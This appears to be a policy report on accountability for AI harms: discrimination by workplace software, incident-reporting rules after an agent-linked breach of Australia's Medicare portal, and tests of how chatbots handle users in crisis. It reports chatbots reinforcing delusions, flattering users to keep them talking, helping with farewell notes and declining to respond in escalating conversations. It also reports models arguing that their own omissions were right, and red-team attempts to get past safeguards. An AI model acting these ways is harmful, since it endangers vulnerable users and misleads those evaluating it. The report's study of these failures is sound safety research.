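The cause could lie in several places. The supplier might have trained the software on records from managers who disciplined Black workers more often. The employer might have assigned more Black workers to an area where a faulty scanner made everyone look slow. Or the software might produce similar scores for both groups while managers ignore the warnings about white staff. Each cause needs a different remedy, and retraining the model would not fix the scanner or make managers act on the warnings they ignore.

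The worker could then choose between several authorities. She could take her employer to an employment tribunal for discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees equality law, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with the use of her personal data. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with remits relating to AI, none dedicated to it. Regulators giving evidence to the committee in February 2026 warned that legal powers alone would not be enough and asked for more money and closer cooperation.

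The committee found that no single body coordinates all this work, so some people suffer harm and cannot get redress. It also objected that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems. For example, a supplier's contract can make the customer responsible for checking that the software is lawful. The warehouse company would then have to answer for a model it did not train and may not be allowed to inspect.

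The committee holds that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. In this example, that would sometimes be the supplier and sometimes the employer, because the supplier has no control over a broken scanner or a prejudiced manager. A law that moved all liability to developers would make the opposite mistake from the present law. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more balanced proposal, one of the committee's 20 recommendations, which would give both developers and deployers duties of due diligence, requiring each to look for problems in the part it controls.

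Until Parliament acts, the courts will have to divide responsibility under existing law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for unintended harm caused by AI. The statement is guidance and doesn't bind a court, according to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It may help a lawyer decide whom to sue, but a worker would still have to find out some other way that software had discriminated against her.

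British regulators can look for harm from deployed systems without waiting for a complaint. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. The audits found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from candidates' names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. But the companies had agreed to the audits, and the ICO enforces data protection law, which covers only part of discrimination.

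Britain still has a gap in how it regulates discrimination by AI systems, although such discrimination is illegal and several bodies deal with parts of it. The equality regulator has a duty to act but few technical staff. The AI Security Institute has the technical staff, but ministers removed bias from its remit in 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office has some technical staff and some duty to act, but only under data protection law. If many employers used a frontier model that discriminated, several regulators could therefore be responsible for dealing with it, but none would have the task of finding the fault before those employers started using the model.

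### What technical bodies have done in practice

There are very few documented cases of a technical institute helping to take a harm from complaint to remedy. No AI safety institute appears to have published a case in which it reproduced the fault behind a person's complaint and a regulator then used its findings to obtain a remedy. Some of this work may be confidential, Australia's institute is new, and Britain's has mostly studied other subjects.

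Two national institutes have been involved in the response to an incident. The Australian institute took part in the review of the Medicare incident, alongside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, but missed the first nine days. The review brought together people who test models and the agency that had suffered the breach. Canada's institute examined OpenAI's procedures after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, at a minister's request, and has not published a report.

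Older technical bodies have gone further by testing systems without waiting for a complaint. In 2019 NIST, which later became home to the American AI institute, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces much more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. NIST ran the same test on every algorithm, using millions of existing photographs, so buyers and legislators could compare the results. Some algorithms showed little or no difference between groups, so suppliers could not claim the problem was unavoidable.

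A test can find a fault in a deployed system without the regulator hearing about it. In December 2025 the Home Office acknowledged that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found bias in face recognition software that police forces used to search their database. At some settings, the software was more likely to produce wrong matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, then complained that nobody had told it about the problem, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

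A technical body can help a regulator by ruling out a cause of harm as well as by finding one. In 2010, for example, the US highway safety agency asked NASA to help find out whether faulty electronics were making Toyotas accelerate without warning. NASA's engineers examined the software and bombarded vehicles with electromagnetic radiation, but found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. When the highway agency published the results in 2011, it said the only known causes were still sticking pedals and badly fitted floor mats. Toyota had begun recalling cars for these problems before NASA got involved.

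An AI safety institute could do the same with the warehouse software by giving it pairs of records that differ only in details associated with ethnicity and comparing the scores. If the scores matched, the regulator could turn to the employer's data and managers. If they differed, the regulator could ask the supplier for its training records and would have a much better idea of what to look for in them. NASA had an advantage, though, because the highway agency could compel Toyota to cooperate. An institute without legal powers would need either the company's consent or a regulator willing to use its legal powers.

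An institute could also help a regulator write its questions to companies. Asking a company whether its model is biased invites a reassuring answer. An engineer would know to ask for the flag rate and number of people in each group, the version of the model and the date of its last change. Helping with these questions would take perhaps an afternoon, and a small institute such as Australia's could do it for several regulators every month.

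### Who has to report what

An incident report can shorten the process because the company filing it already holds much of the evidence. When the Medicare breach happened, Australia had no general requirement for AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Its main cyber security and privacy laws place reporting duties on the organisation that was attacked or held the data. That arrangement fails when the developer knows about the attack and the victim doesn't.

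The Australian government now plans to require frontier developers to notify a new AI safety regulator of incidents. Burke wants them to do so "immediately", according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, but the proposals do not yet set a deadline in hours or days. Ministers intend to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The EU's AI Act has one scheme for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and managing workers, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. California passed a law on frontier models in 2025. Much older rules for medical devices and personal data also apply to AI products in those fields.

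| Scheme | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, proposed | Frontier AI developers | AI safety incidents, possibly including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | The planned AI safety regulator | No deadline set yet |
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider; a firm using the system must also pass on what it finds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | A national market regulator | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive incidents |
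| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | Serious incidents | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California, frontier models | The developer | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, to any suitable authority |
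| Australia, medical devices | The manufacturer or the company that supplies the device in Australia | Deaths, serious injuries and events that could have caused them | The Therapeutic Goods Administration | Within 48 hours, 10 days or 30 days, depending on severity |
| UK, personal data | The organisation responsible for the data | Breaches likely to put people's rights at risk | The ICO | Within 72 hours where feasible |

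Few of these schemes would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Nobody was killed or injured, the experimental model was not a high-risk product under the EU's definition, and the review found no sign of access to individual patients' records. The EU's code for general-purpose models comes closest because it covers serious cyber security breaches involving a model, but it is doubtful that it would apply to an internal model the company never intended to sell. Australian officials wrote their proposal with this breach in mind, and it should cover similar breaches in future.

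A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of recording the incident on 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. With a 15-day limit, it would have known two weeks sooner. Neither limit would have affected the first 54 days, because such deadlines usually run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that doesn't monitor its agents could stay unaware for months without missing the deadline. Australia would therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting, and could include the monitoring duty in the security controls it proposes for every stage of development.

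OpenAI sent its warning to the agency whose portal had the flaw. This made sense for repairing the portal, but the institute and the national cyber security officials also needed the warning. A single national contact point could pass each report to all of them on the same day, and overseas developers would not have to work out which of several Australian agencies to email.

If developers must quickly report every strange thing an agent does, a small regulator could receive thousands of notices and miss the few that matter. The medical device rules are a reasonable model, with a deadline of two days for reporting a serious threat to public health and 30 days for a near miss. The EU lets a company send an incomplete first report and complete it later, which would have addressed Kwon's reason for waiting.

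Only the EU's scheme clearly covers discrimination. Under its rules for high-risk AI systems, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident, so the supplier of the warehouse software might have to report it. The reporting deadline matters only once somebody notices the pattern, which requires statistics that many suppliers don't collect. Australia's proposed definition is broad enough to include discrimination, but the review's examples are misbehaving agents and cyber attacks, and a regulator designed around those could easily treat a biased disciplinary system as another body's responsibility. The British Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes its chair, Alex Sobel, as saying that no country yet has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose".

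## What tests show about chatbots and mental health

When a chatbot worsens a user's mental health, the only record is usually a private conversation, which the developer holds and few outsiders read. Researchers have therefore turned to simulation. In 2026, several groups tested dozens of chatbots by simulating users in crisis and scoring the replies.

It is easy to read too much into the results because a bad reply, a harmful conversation and a worse outcome for a person are different things. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave a bad reply when it agreed with the man about the coded messages, and a researcher could provoke the same reply in a few seconds. The harmful conversation was the weeks he and the chatbot spent finding more messages, and someone would have to read much of it to recognise that it was harmful. The outcome was that he stopped taking his medication and lost his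 job. Blaming the chatbot for that would require knowing what would have happened without it, and he may well have been ill before the conversation began.

### How far the newest models have improved

The broadest test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. For an evaluation published in August 2026, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

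OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the invented users realistic. They scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026). Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare consumer apps with the APIs that programmers use.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model. The range was 69 to 82 per cent for three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and did more to connect people with human help.

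That is a big improvement. But Transluce designed many of its test users as difficult cases, so the figure of up to 36 per cent doesn't show how often real conversations about delusions go wrong. The comparison with older models is also imperfect. Their developers had withdrawn them from the consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, without the safeguards that most people would have had at the time.

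The remaining failures tend to occur when a user asks for help with a task. Recent models often help with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggest the user is writing about themselves, and a few still help with farewell notes. Fried and Mills add that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support and then supply the text they asked for, so a test that only checks for a helpline number would pass the reply.

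Transluce found that the consumer apps showed banners pointing to sources of help, but did not find that models were otherwise generally safer in the apps. In the McGill audit described earlier, by contrast, ChatGPT's app tested safer than the programmers' version. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also found that Meta AI's app blocks harmful requests before the model can respond. But the two projects tested different things. The McGill auditors tried to get past the safeguards, and a filter can probably detect a blunt request for self-harm advice more easily than a delusion that unfolds over 20 messages.

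### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Scale AI, the company behind the American centre's chemistry benchmark, has also built a test of how models respond to suicidal users. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes 718 English conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation has a list of about ten things that a good reply should do, usually drafted by a model and heavily rewritten by a clinician. A panel of three AI judges scored 25 models, and its agreement with individual clinicians was slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another.

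The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88 per cent of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71 per cent. Models rarely moralised or said anything harmful. They were much worse at calming a situation down, where the median model met 46 per cent of the criteria and the best met 75 per cent. Since one released model can do this fairly well, a limit in the technology is unlikely to explain why the others fail.

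The study's most striking figure is easy to misread. When a model fully recognised a crisis, it missed at least one step for getting the person help in 35.3 per cent of conversations. That is not the same as offering no help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these conversations and found that 18 per cent offered no route to human help in the final reply and 5.5 per cent offered none at any point. If all the other conversations did offer a route, the rates among recognised crises are:

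- no route in the final reply: 0.353 × 0.18, or about 6 per cent;
- no route at any point: 0.353 × 0.055, or about 2 per cent.

Two per cent is far less alarming than 35 per cent, but it is still high when the subject is suicide. The rest of the gap is mostly incomplete or generic guidance, such as answers that leave out the particular crisis service the clinician had in mind.

Rein and colleagues also had models choose between their own failed reply and one that met the criterion. Most of the lost marks were for criteria that a model could apply correctly when given them, but without them it didn't rate its own reply as worse. Models often generated arguments that the omission was right. A developer could change this in training, but someone would first have to decide whether the clinicians' standard or the model's was better.

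One model returned no response in 7.5 per cent of conversations. The rate was 34 per cent in conversations that fitted a pattern of escalation, but under 1 per cent in those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have counted every missing response as a success.

DistressBench assumes American crisis services, and longer replies tend to score higher. Muse Spark's typical reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space, but a frightened person may not read 747 words. Rein and colleagues do not claim that the scores are linked to real-world harm.

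### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

Companion apps offer a character for the user to befriend. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared two of these apps with four general-purpose chatbots. Most of the team work for Singapore's media regulator, and one belongs to the research organisation FAR.AI.

An AI model played six invented users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. The team ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each through the products' public interfaces. Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

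| Product | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General-purpose | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General-purpose | 10.0% |

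A regulator can't treat every general-purpose chatbot as the safer kind of product, because Grok recognised the risk in 85 per cent of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. When the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, Grok's figure in the table rose from 65 to 100 per cent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23 to 10 per cent. The companion apps also became more harmful at the planning stage, more often supplying harmful instructions or encouraging the plan.

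The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. OpenAI makes both the judge model and GPT-5.5, one of the chatbots tested, and six outside experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the judge's verdicts. Either the judge was strict or the chatbots were worse than they look, because even Claude Sonnet 5 was flagged at least once in 47 per cent of its conversations. With 120 conversations per row, Claude had 12 bad conversations and GPT-5.5 had 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 10 and 92.5 per cent is too large for chance to explain.

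The regulator ran this test without involving the developers, since anyone can open an account with a companion app. Safety institutes have begun to do similar work. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute took part in a study published in Nature Medicine in August, which tested nine chatbots using 30 user profiles and 810 simulated conversations.

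### Subtle signs and long conversations

Chatbots handle an open statement of suicidal intent better than a hint. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Grin Lord, who runs the AI testing company Mpathic, says most people reveal their risk through behaviour over time. For example, a user might ask for help planning a diet of 500 calories a day. Common Sense Media (2025), an American children's advocacy group, also found that chatbots missed clear warning signs, which it called "missed breadcrumbs", and got sidetracked by details or offered medical explanations.

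In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 documented cases involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide into 2,160 scenarios and ran each with four models. An AI judge decided that 37 per cent of the rated replies made matters worse and 53 per cent improved them. However, the judge saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so the study measures individual replies even though it is based on long conversations. The models tested are also more than a year old.

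Alongside its main test, DistressBench has 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to get one Google model to commit violations. The model committed at least one in 18 of the conversations, most often by flattering or agreeing with the user to keep the conversation going. This is worrying for a model that passes ordinary refusal tests, but the result covers only one model, and the testers were trying to make it fail.

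Clinicians also find it hard to say where a conversation goes wrong. When Rein and colleagues asked them to label shorter conversations one reply at a time, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The same clinicians agreed reasonably well about final replies (0.64). The team withdrew its attempt to measure decline over a conversation. Until there is a better method, a regulator trying to prove gradual harm will struggle to find experts who agree on when it began.

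404 Media describes a study of delusional users in which the safer models, the newest GPT model and Claude, grew more cautious as the chat went on. Grok and Gemini did worst. Longer conversations therefore don't always make a chatbot worse, and developers can make them safer, but an institute has to test a model in long conversations to find out whether its developer has done so.

### Why evidence about outcomes is thin

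In August 2026, Diel, Torous and colleagues published the fullest survey of the research so far, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They searched 3,137 papers, a few of them preprints, and kept 119.

| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Test questions put to chatbots (18 papers) |
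| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | Interviews and correlations, with three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations (19 papers) |
| Psychosis | 7 | Argument and opinion (6 papers) |

The review lists 22 types of harm, among them suicidal crises, dependence, false information and leaks of private data. The list comes from the 32 papers in the first row, so it reflects what experts worry about and doesn't measure how often these harms occur. The best causal evidence concerns people who let a chatbot do their thinking and then perform worse on their own. There is almost no causal evidence on psychosis, the subject of some of the most frightening news stories. Only two of the papers on mental health support examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

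Unhappy people seek out chatbots, which makes it harder to tell whether chatbots harm them. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 people, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results. Both findings suggest that heavy use is often a symptom of unhappiness. They don't rule out serious harm to a small number of people, which would not show up in an average over a few thousand.

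A trial would have to be enormous to detect such harm. If, for illustration, one person in 10,000 suffered a grave outcome each year and a chatbot raised the rate to 1.2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 4.3 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers also could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous.

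Observing ordinary users avoids the ethical problem, but the evidence is scattered. The company has the conversations, a hospital or coroner may know what happened afterwards, and nobody routinely links the two. Tech Policy Press attributes much of the lack of knowledge to deliberate secrecy by technology companies. That is a fair explanation for the lack of conversation data, but even a company that published all its data would not know which users had later been hospitalised.

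Even a complete transcript may not show whether a chatbot kept someone from confiding in other people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. A clinician could grade every reply she received, but the grades would not show whether, without the chatbot, she would have told one of those people or no one.

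### What chatbots may do for people

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out research on benefits, and they warn against concluding from their review that chatbots do more harm than good. They note that chatbots look promising as clinical tools in early reviews of trials, and that some users find a bond with a chatbot helpful.

The best-known example is Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College profiled in *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026). In 2025 its developers published a randomised trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among those using Therabot, a much bigger improvement than among those on a waiting list. This is evidence about outcomes, and it is better than anything available on the harms. But the team built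 Therabot for therapy and supervised its conversations, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would help someone using it alone. It is also easier to outperform a waiting list than another treatment.

Few chatbot treatments based on language models have had rigorous efficacy tests. A widely quoted figure is 16 per cent, which SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) traces to a preprint from April.

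People are already using chatbots for mental health advice without waiting for the trials. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 did so in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the US Congress's auditors. Some of them had no therapist to go to. If a regulator made chatbots refuse all such conversations, it would prevent some harm but also take away some people's only help. Nobody can yet say which effect would be larger.

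### The arithmetic of rare failures

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Fried and Mills that "there are always going to be failures". If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and conversations fail independently, the chance that a test of n conversations finds no failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^n. The rate is illustrative, as no developer appears to have published a real one.

| Conversations tested | Chance of finding no failure |
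|---|---|
| 650 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

Transluce's 50,000 conversations average about 650 per model version, so even the largest study falls in the top row. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a developer who tested 1,000 would see no failures nine times out of ten and could release the product in good faith. About 10,000 in every 100 million conversations would then go badly wrong. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so it would pass 100 million conversations in less than a day even if each user had only one a week.

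OpenAI has published figures on how many of its users show signs of crisis. The most recent date from October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports the percentages:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
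| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These figures come from OpenAI's own automated classifiers, and nobody outside the company has verified them. They count people in a week, while the illustrative failure rate counts conversations, and a user in crisis may still get a good reply. By this rough comparison, signs of suicidal intent are 15 times as common as the imagined failure. If only one in 100 of the people showing those signs had a conversation that went badly wrong, that would be 12,000 people a week, or about one user in 67,000.

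A tester who sampled 1,000 ChatGPT users at random would have about a 98.5 per cent chance of missing this problem. A tester who simulated 1,000 suicidal users would expect to see it ten times, and would almost certainly see it at least once. This is a strong argument for the tests described above, which all focus on people in distress.

Testing chatbots with invented users works only if those users resemble real ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, objects that existing tests are small and that nobody knows how closely their language matches real use. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a company in the field with an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. For example, a tester who invents a thousand users who say they feel suicidal will learn little about how a chatbot responds to someone who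 only asks for a diet plan.

### What an institute could find before release

An institute with access to an unreleased model could run most of these simulations on it. It would also need the finished app to test safeguards that work outside the model's replies. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that one such safeguard, alerts to parents, had failed. Scoring the model's replies would not have revealed this failure, but testing the app with linked parent and teenager accounts might have.

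| Failure | Before release | What only data from use can add |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a user who openly mentions suicide | An institute can test for it cheaply | Whether it still happens at very low rates |
| Agreeing with an obvious delusion | An institute can test for it and compare models | How many users bring such beliefs to the chatbot |
| Helping with a farewell note despite signs of distress | An institute can test for it if clinicians write the signs into the conversation | Disguises that nobody thought of |
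| Giving no helpline, or one in the wrong country | An institute can test for it, country by country | Whether anyone calls |
| Failing to alert a parent | An institute can test for it in the finished app | Whether alerts arrive in time and what parents do |
| Reinforcing a belief over weeks | Partly, with long simulations and the memory feature on | How real users change in response |
| A rare failure of an unknown kind | Mostly by luck | That it exists, and roughly how often |
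| Dependence, lost sleep or withdrawal from other people | No, because an invented user has no life to damage | Changes over time, if researchers also follow the users |

Institutes could start with the first five rows. This work requires clinicians and local knowledge more than secret facilities, and Scale AI and the Singaporean regulator have shown that a small team can do it. A good result would not certify that a chatbot is safe, but it would mean that the developer had dealt with known failures. The developers of some products in Liao and colleagues' study had plainly not done so.

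The last two rows require someone to examine real use. OpenAI already does some monitoring. It has written detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations and tracks its models against them before and after deployment. But it is unclear whether this monitoring can keep up with use. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep pace with the disturbing messages it had to review.

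An institute does not have to read those messages. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce patterns without handing over conversations, and they could give an institute the same every month, along with counts of each kind of failure and the number of conversations searched. A sudden rise in failures after a model update would be visible within weeks. But researchers can't tell from a chat log why a user stopped writing. That person may have recovered, moved to another app or died. To find out, researchers would need the user's consent to follow them up or a lawful way to consult health records.

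## Who is responsible when a chatbot harms mental health

Suppose the man who thinks strangers are sending him coded messages is 45, lives in Australia and has been talking to a general-purpose chatbot. The company doesn't sell it as therapy, and its terms tell users not to rely on it for medical advice. After he loses his job, his sister reads several weeks of the conversations and wants someone in authority to examine the product.

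As of December 2026, no Australian public body has all three things it would need to deal with her complaint properly: a duty that covers this kind of harm, legal power over the company, and data on whether the same thing is happening to other users.

### What the Australian bodies could do

The AI Safety Institute has the widest duty, and it could test whether the chatbot's model goes along with similar beliefs. But it has no legal powers and doesn't take complaints from the public. Microsoft has promised to work with it on emotional dependency and may provide some data, but only about its own products.

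The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has much stronger powers, but only over medicines, medical devices and similar products. The Black Dog Institute's *AI in Mental Health Roundtable Report* (2026) concludes that general-purpose chatbots do not meet the TGA's definition of a medical device, because they are not designed to diagnose, assess or treat mental illness. The institute, which researches mental health, wrote the report after a meeting of 40 people in November 2025. Some were specialists in medicine, law or computing, and others had experienced mental illness.

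The eSafety Commissioner already has industry codes for chatbots, which took effect in March 2026. High-risk chatbots must check their users' ages, and general-purpose ones must have controls that block sexual or self-harm conversations. Particle.news' *Australia Registers Enforceable Online Safety Codes Targeting AI Chatbots and Harmful Content* gives the maximum fine as A$49.5 million. The codes exist mainly to protect children, and they do little for adults who never mention suicide or self-harm. When the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, introduced them, she called chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations a "clear and present danger" to children, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025).

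The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can demand documents from a company and take it to court for misleading customers. If the company had advertised its chatbot as safe for people with psychosis, the ACCC would have obvious grounds to investigate, but the company made no such claim. Consumer law also requires suppliers to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, within two days of learning of it. However, the law defines a serious injury as an acute physical one and excludes disorders that develop gradually. A delusion would not count, even if a court agreed that the rule applies to online chatbots.

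The government's current plans for consumer law would not change this. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the joint ministerial statement that Fraser criticised, gives surveillance pricing and shopping by AI agents as examples of the consumer risks that Rowland, Wells and colleagues want to examine.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces privacy law. It could help the man get a copy of his conversations, because people have a right to see the personal information that a company holds about them. It could also act if the company had leaked the conversations or misused what he said about his health. But a company can comply with privacy law even if its chatbot strengthens a user's delusion.

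### The new digital duty of care

On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law that gives online services a "digital duty of care". It passed because of a deal between the government and the Greens, according to So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026). The law covers AI chatbots, and the eSafety Commissioner will enforce it. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger, according to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026). The percentage is larger for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion.

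The duty starts 12 months after the law receives Royal Assent, so it can't apply before late November 2027. Under the draft the government published in September, the existing codes end the day the duty begins.

It is hard to tell whether the duty of care in the Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) will cover the man. The draft protects people of all ages from "seriously harmful material and conduct". Its list of what this means includes child abuse material, threats of violence, support for terrorism, and anything that encourages suicide or self-harm, but not agreeing with a delusion or supporting someone's decision to stop taking medication.

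The draft gives children more protection. It has a second list for them, which includes pornography and the promotion of eating disorders, and it also protects them from harmful design features. In October the House of Representatives passed an amendment extending the children's protections to chatbots. It covers conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House*, 2026). Kate Chaney, the member of parliament who had complained about the safety institute's small budget, proposed the amendment. It does not protect adults, who can become dependent on chatbots in the same way.

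Other parts of the draft might still help the man. A company would have to assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks" of its service in writing, at least once a year and before any change that could add new risks. It would then have to take effective measures against the risks it found. After the tests and news stories of the past two years, a chatbot company could hardly call the risk of reinforcing users' delusions unforeseeable. If it wrote the risk down and did nothing, the commissioner could argue that it had broken the duty, even though delusions are not on the list. The company would probably reply that the assessment supports the duty but can't widen it.

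Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that the final law keeps the annual written assessments. According to Called It, the communications department also says the law requires services to make sure their own features do not cause harm. If that applies to adults, it could cover a memory feature that brings the man's belief back every day. The commissioner's guidance may settle the question; if not, a court may have to.

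Parliament might not need to pass another law to protect people like him. The draft lets the communications minister, after taking the commissioner's advice, add any conduct that may cause serious harm to the list. The wording would be difficult, because adults talk to chatbots about religion, astrology and conspiracy theories, and a ban on agreeing with false beliefs would cover far too much. A narrower rule could apply when a chatbot keeps reinforcing a belief after the user has shown clear signs of illness, such as not sleeping for days or stopping medication because of it.

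The draft law allowed a company to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk. *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final version does not allow cost to count at all. A company therefore couldn't defend a missing safeguard by citing the price of hiring clinicians to design it.

### Britain and the United States

In Britain, a relative of someone harmed by a chatbot could write to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Parliament designed that law mainly for services where users share content or search the web, so a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time can fall outside it. Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, has complained that "some chatbots are currently unregulated" and welcomed the government's announcement that it would extend the law to them. Ministers could probably do this with their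 power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

The extension would help some adults more than others, because the Online Safety Act's rules for adults deal mostly with illegal content. Encouraging someone to kill themselves is a crime in Britain, so Ofcom could act against a chatbot that did it. Ofcom would probably have less power over a chatbot that reinforced a man's delusions by telling him that his neighbours' number plates contain a message for him, because that is legal.

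The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up the review of their therapy chatbots, but the designation doesn't guarantee approval.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can also order companies to give it information even when it doesn't suspect them of an offence. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, mostly to find out how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. The inquiry could supply some of the missing data, but it focuses on minors and can't force companies to change their products.

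American states have moved faster. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, counts almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed laws. Most of these laws are meant to reduce emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, so they are closer to the man's case than anything in the Australian or British rules. Ten of them have specific provisions for minors, partly because a White House order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws makes an exception for child safety.

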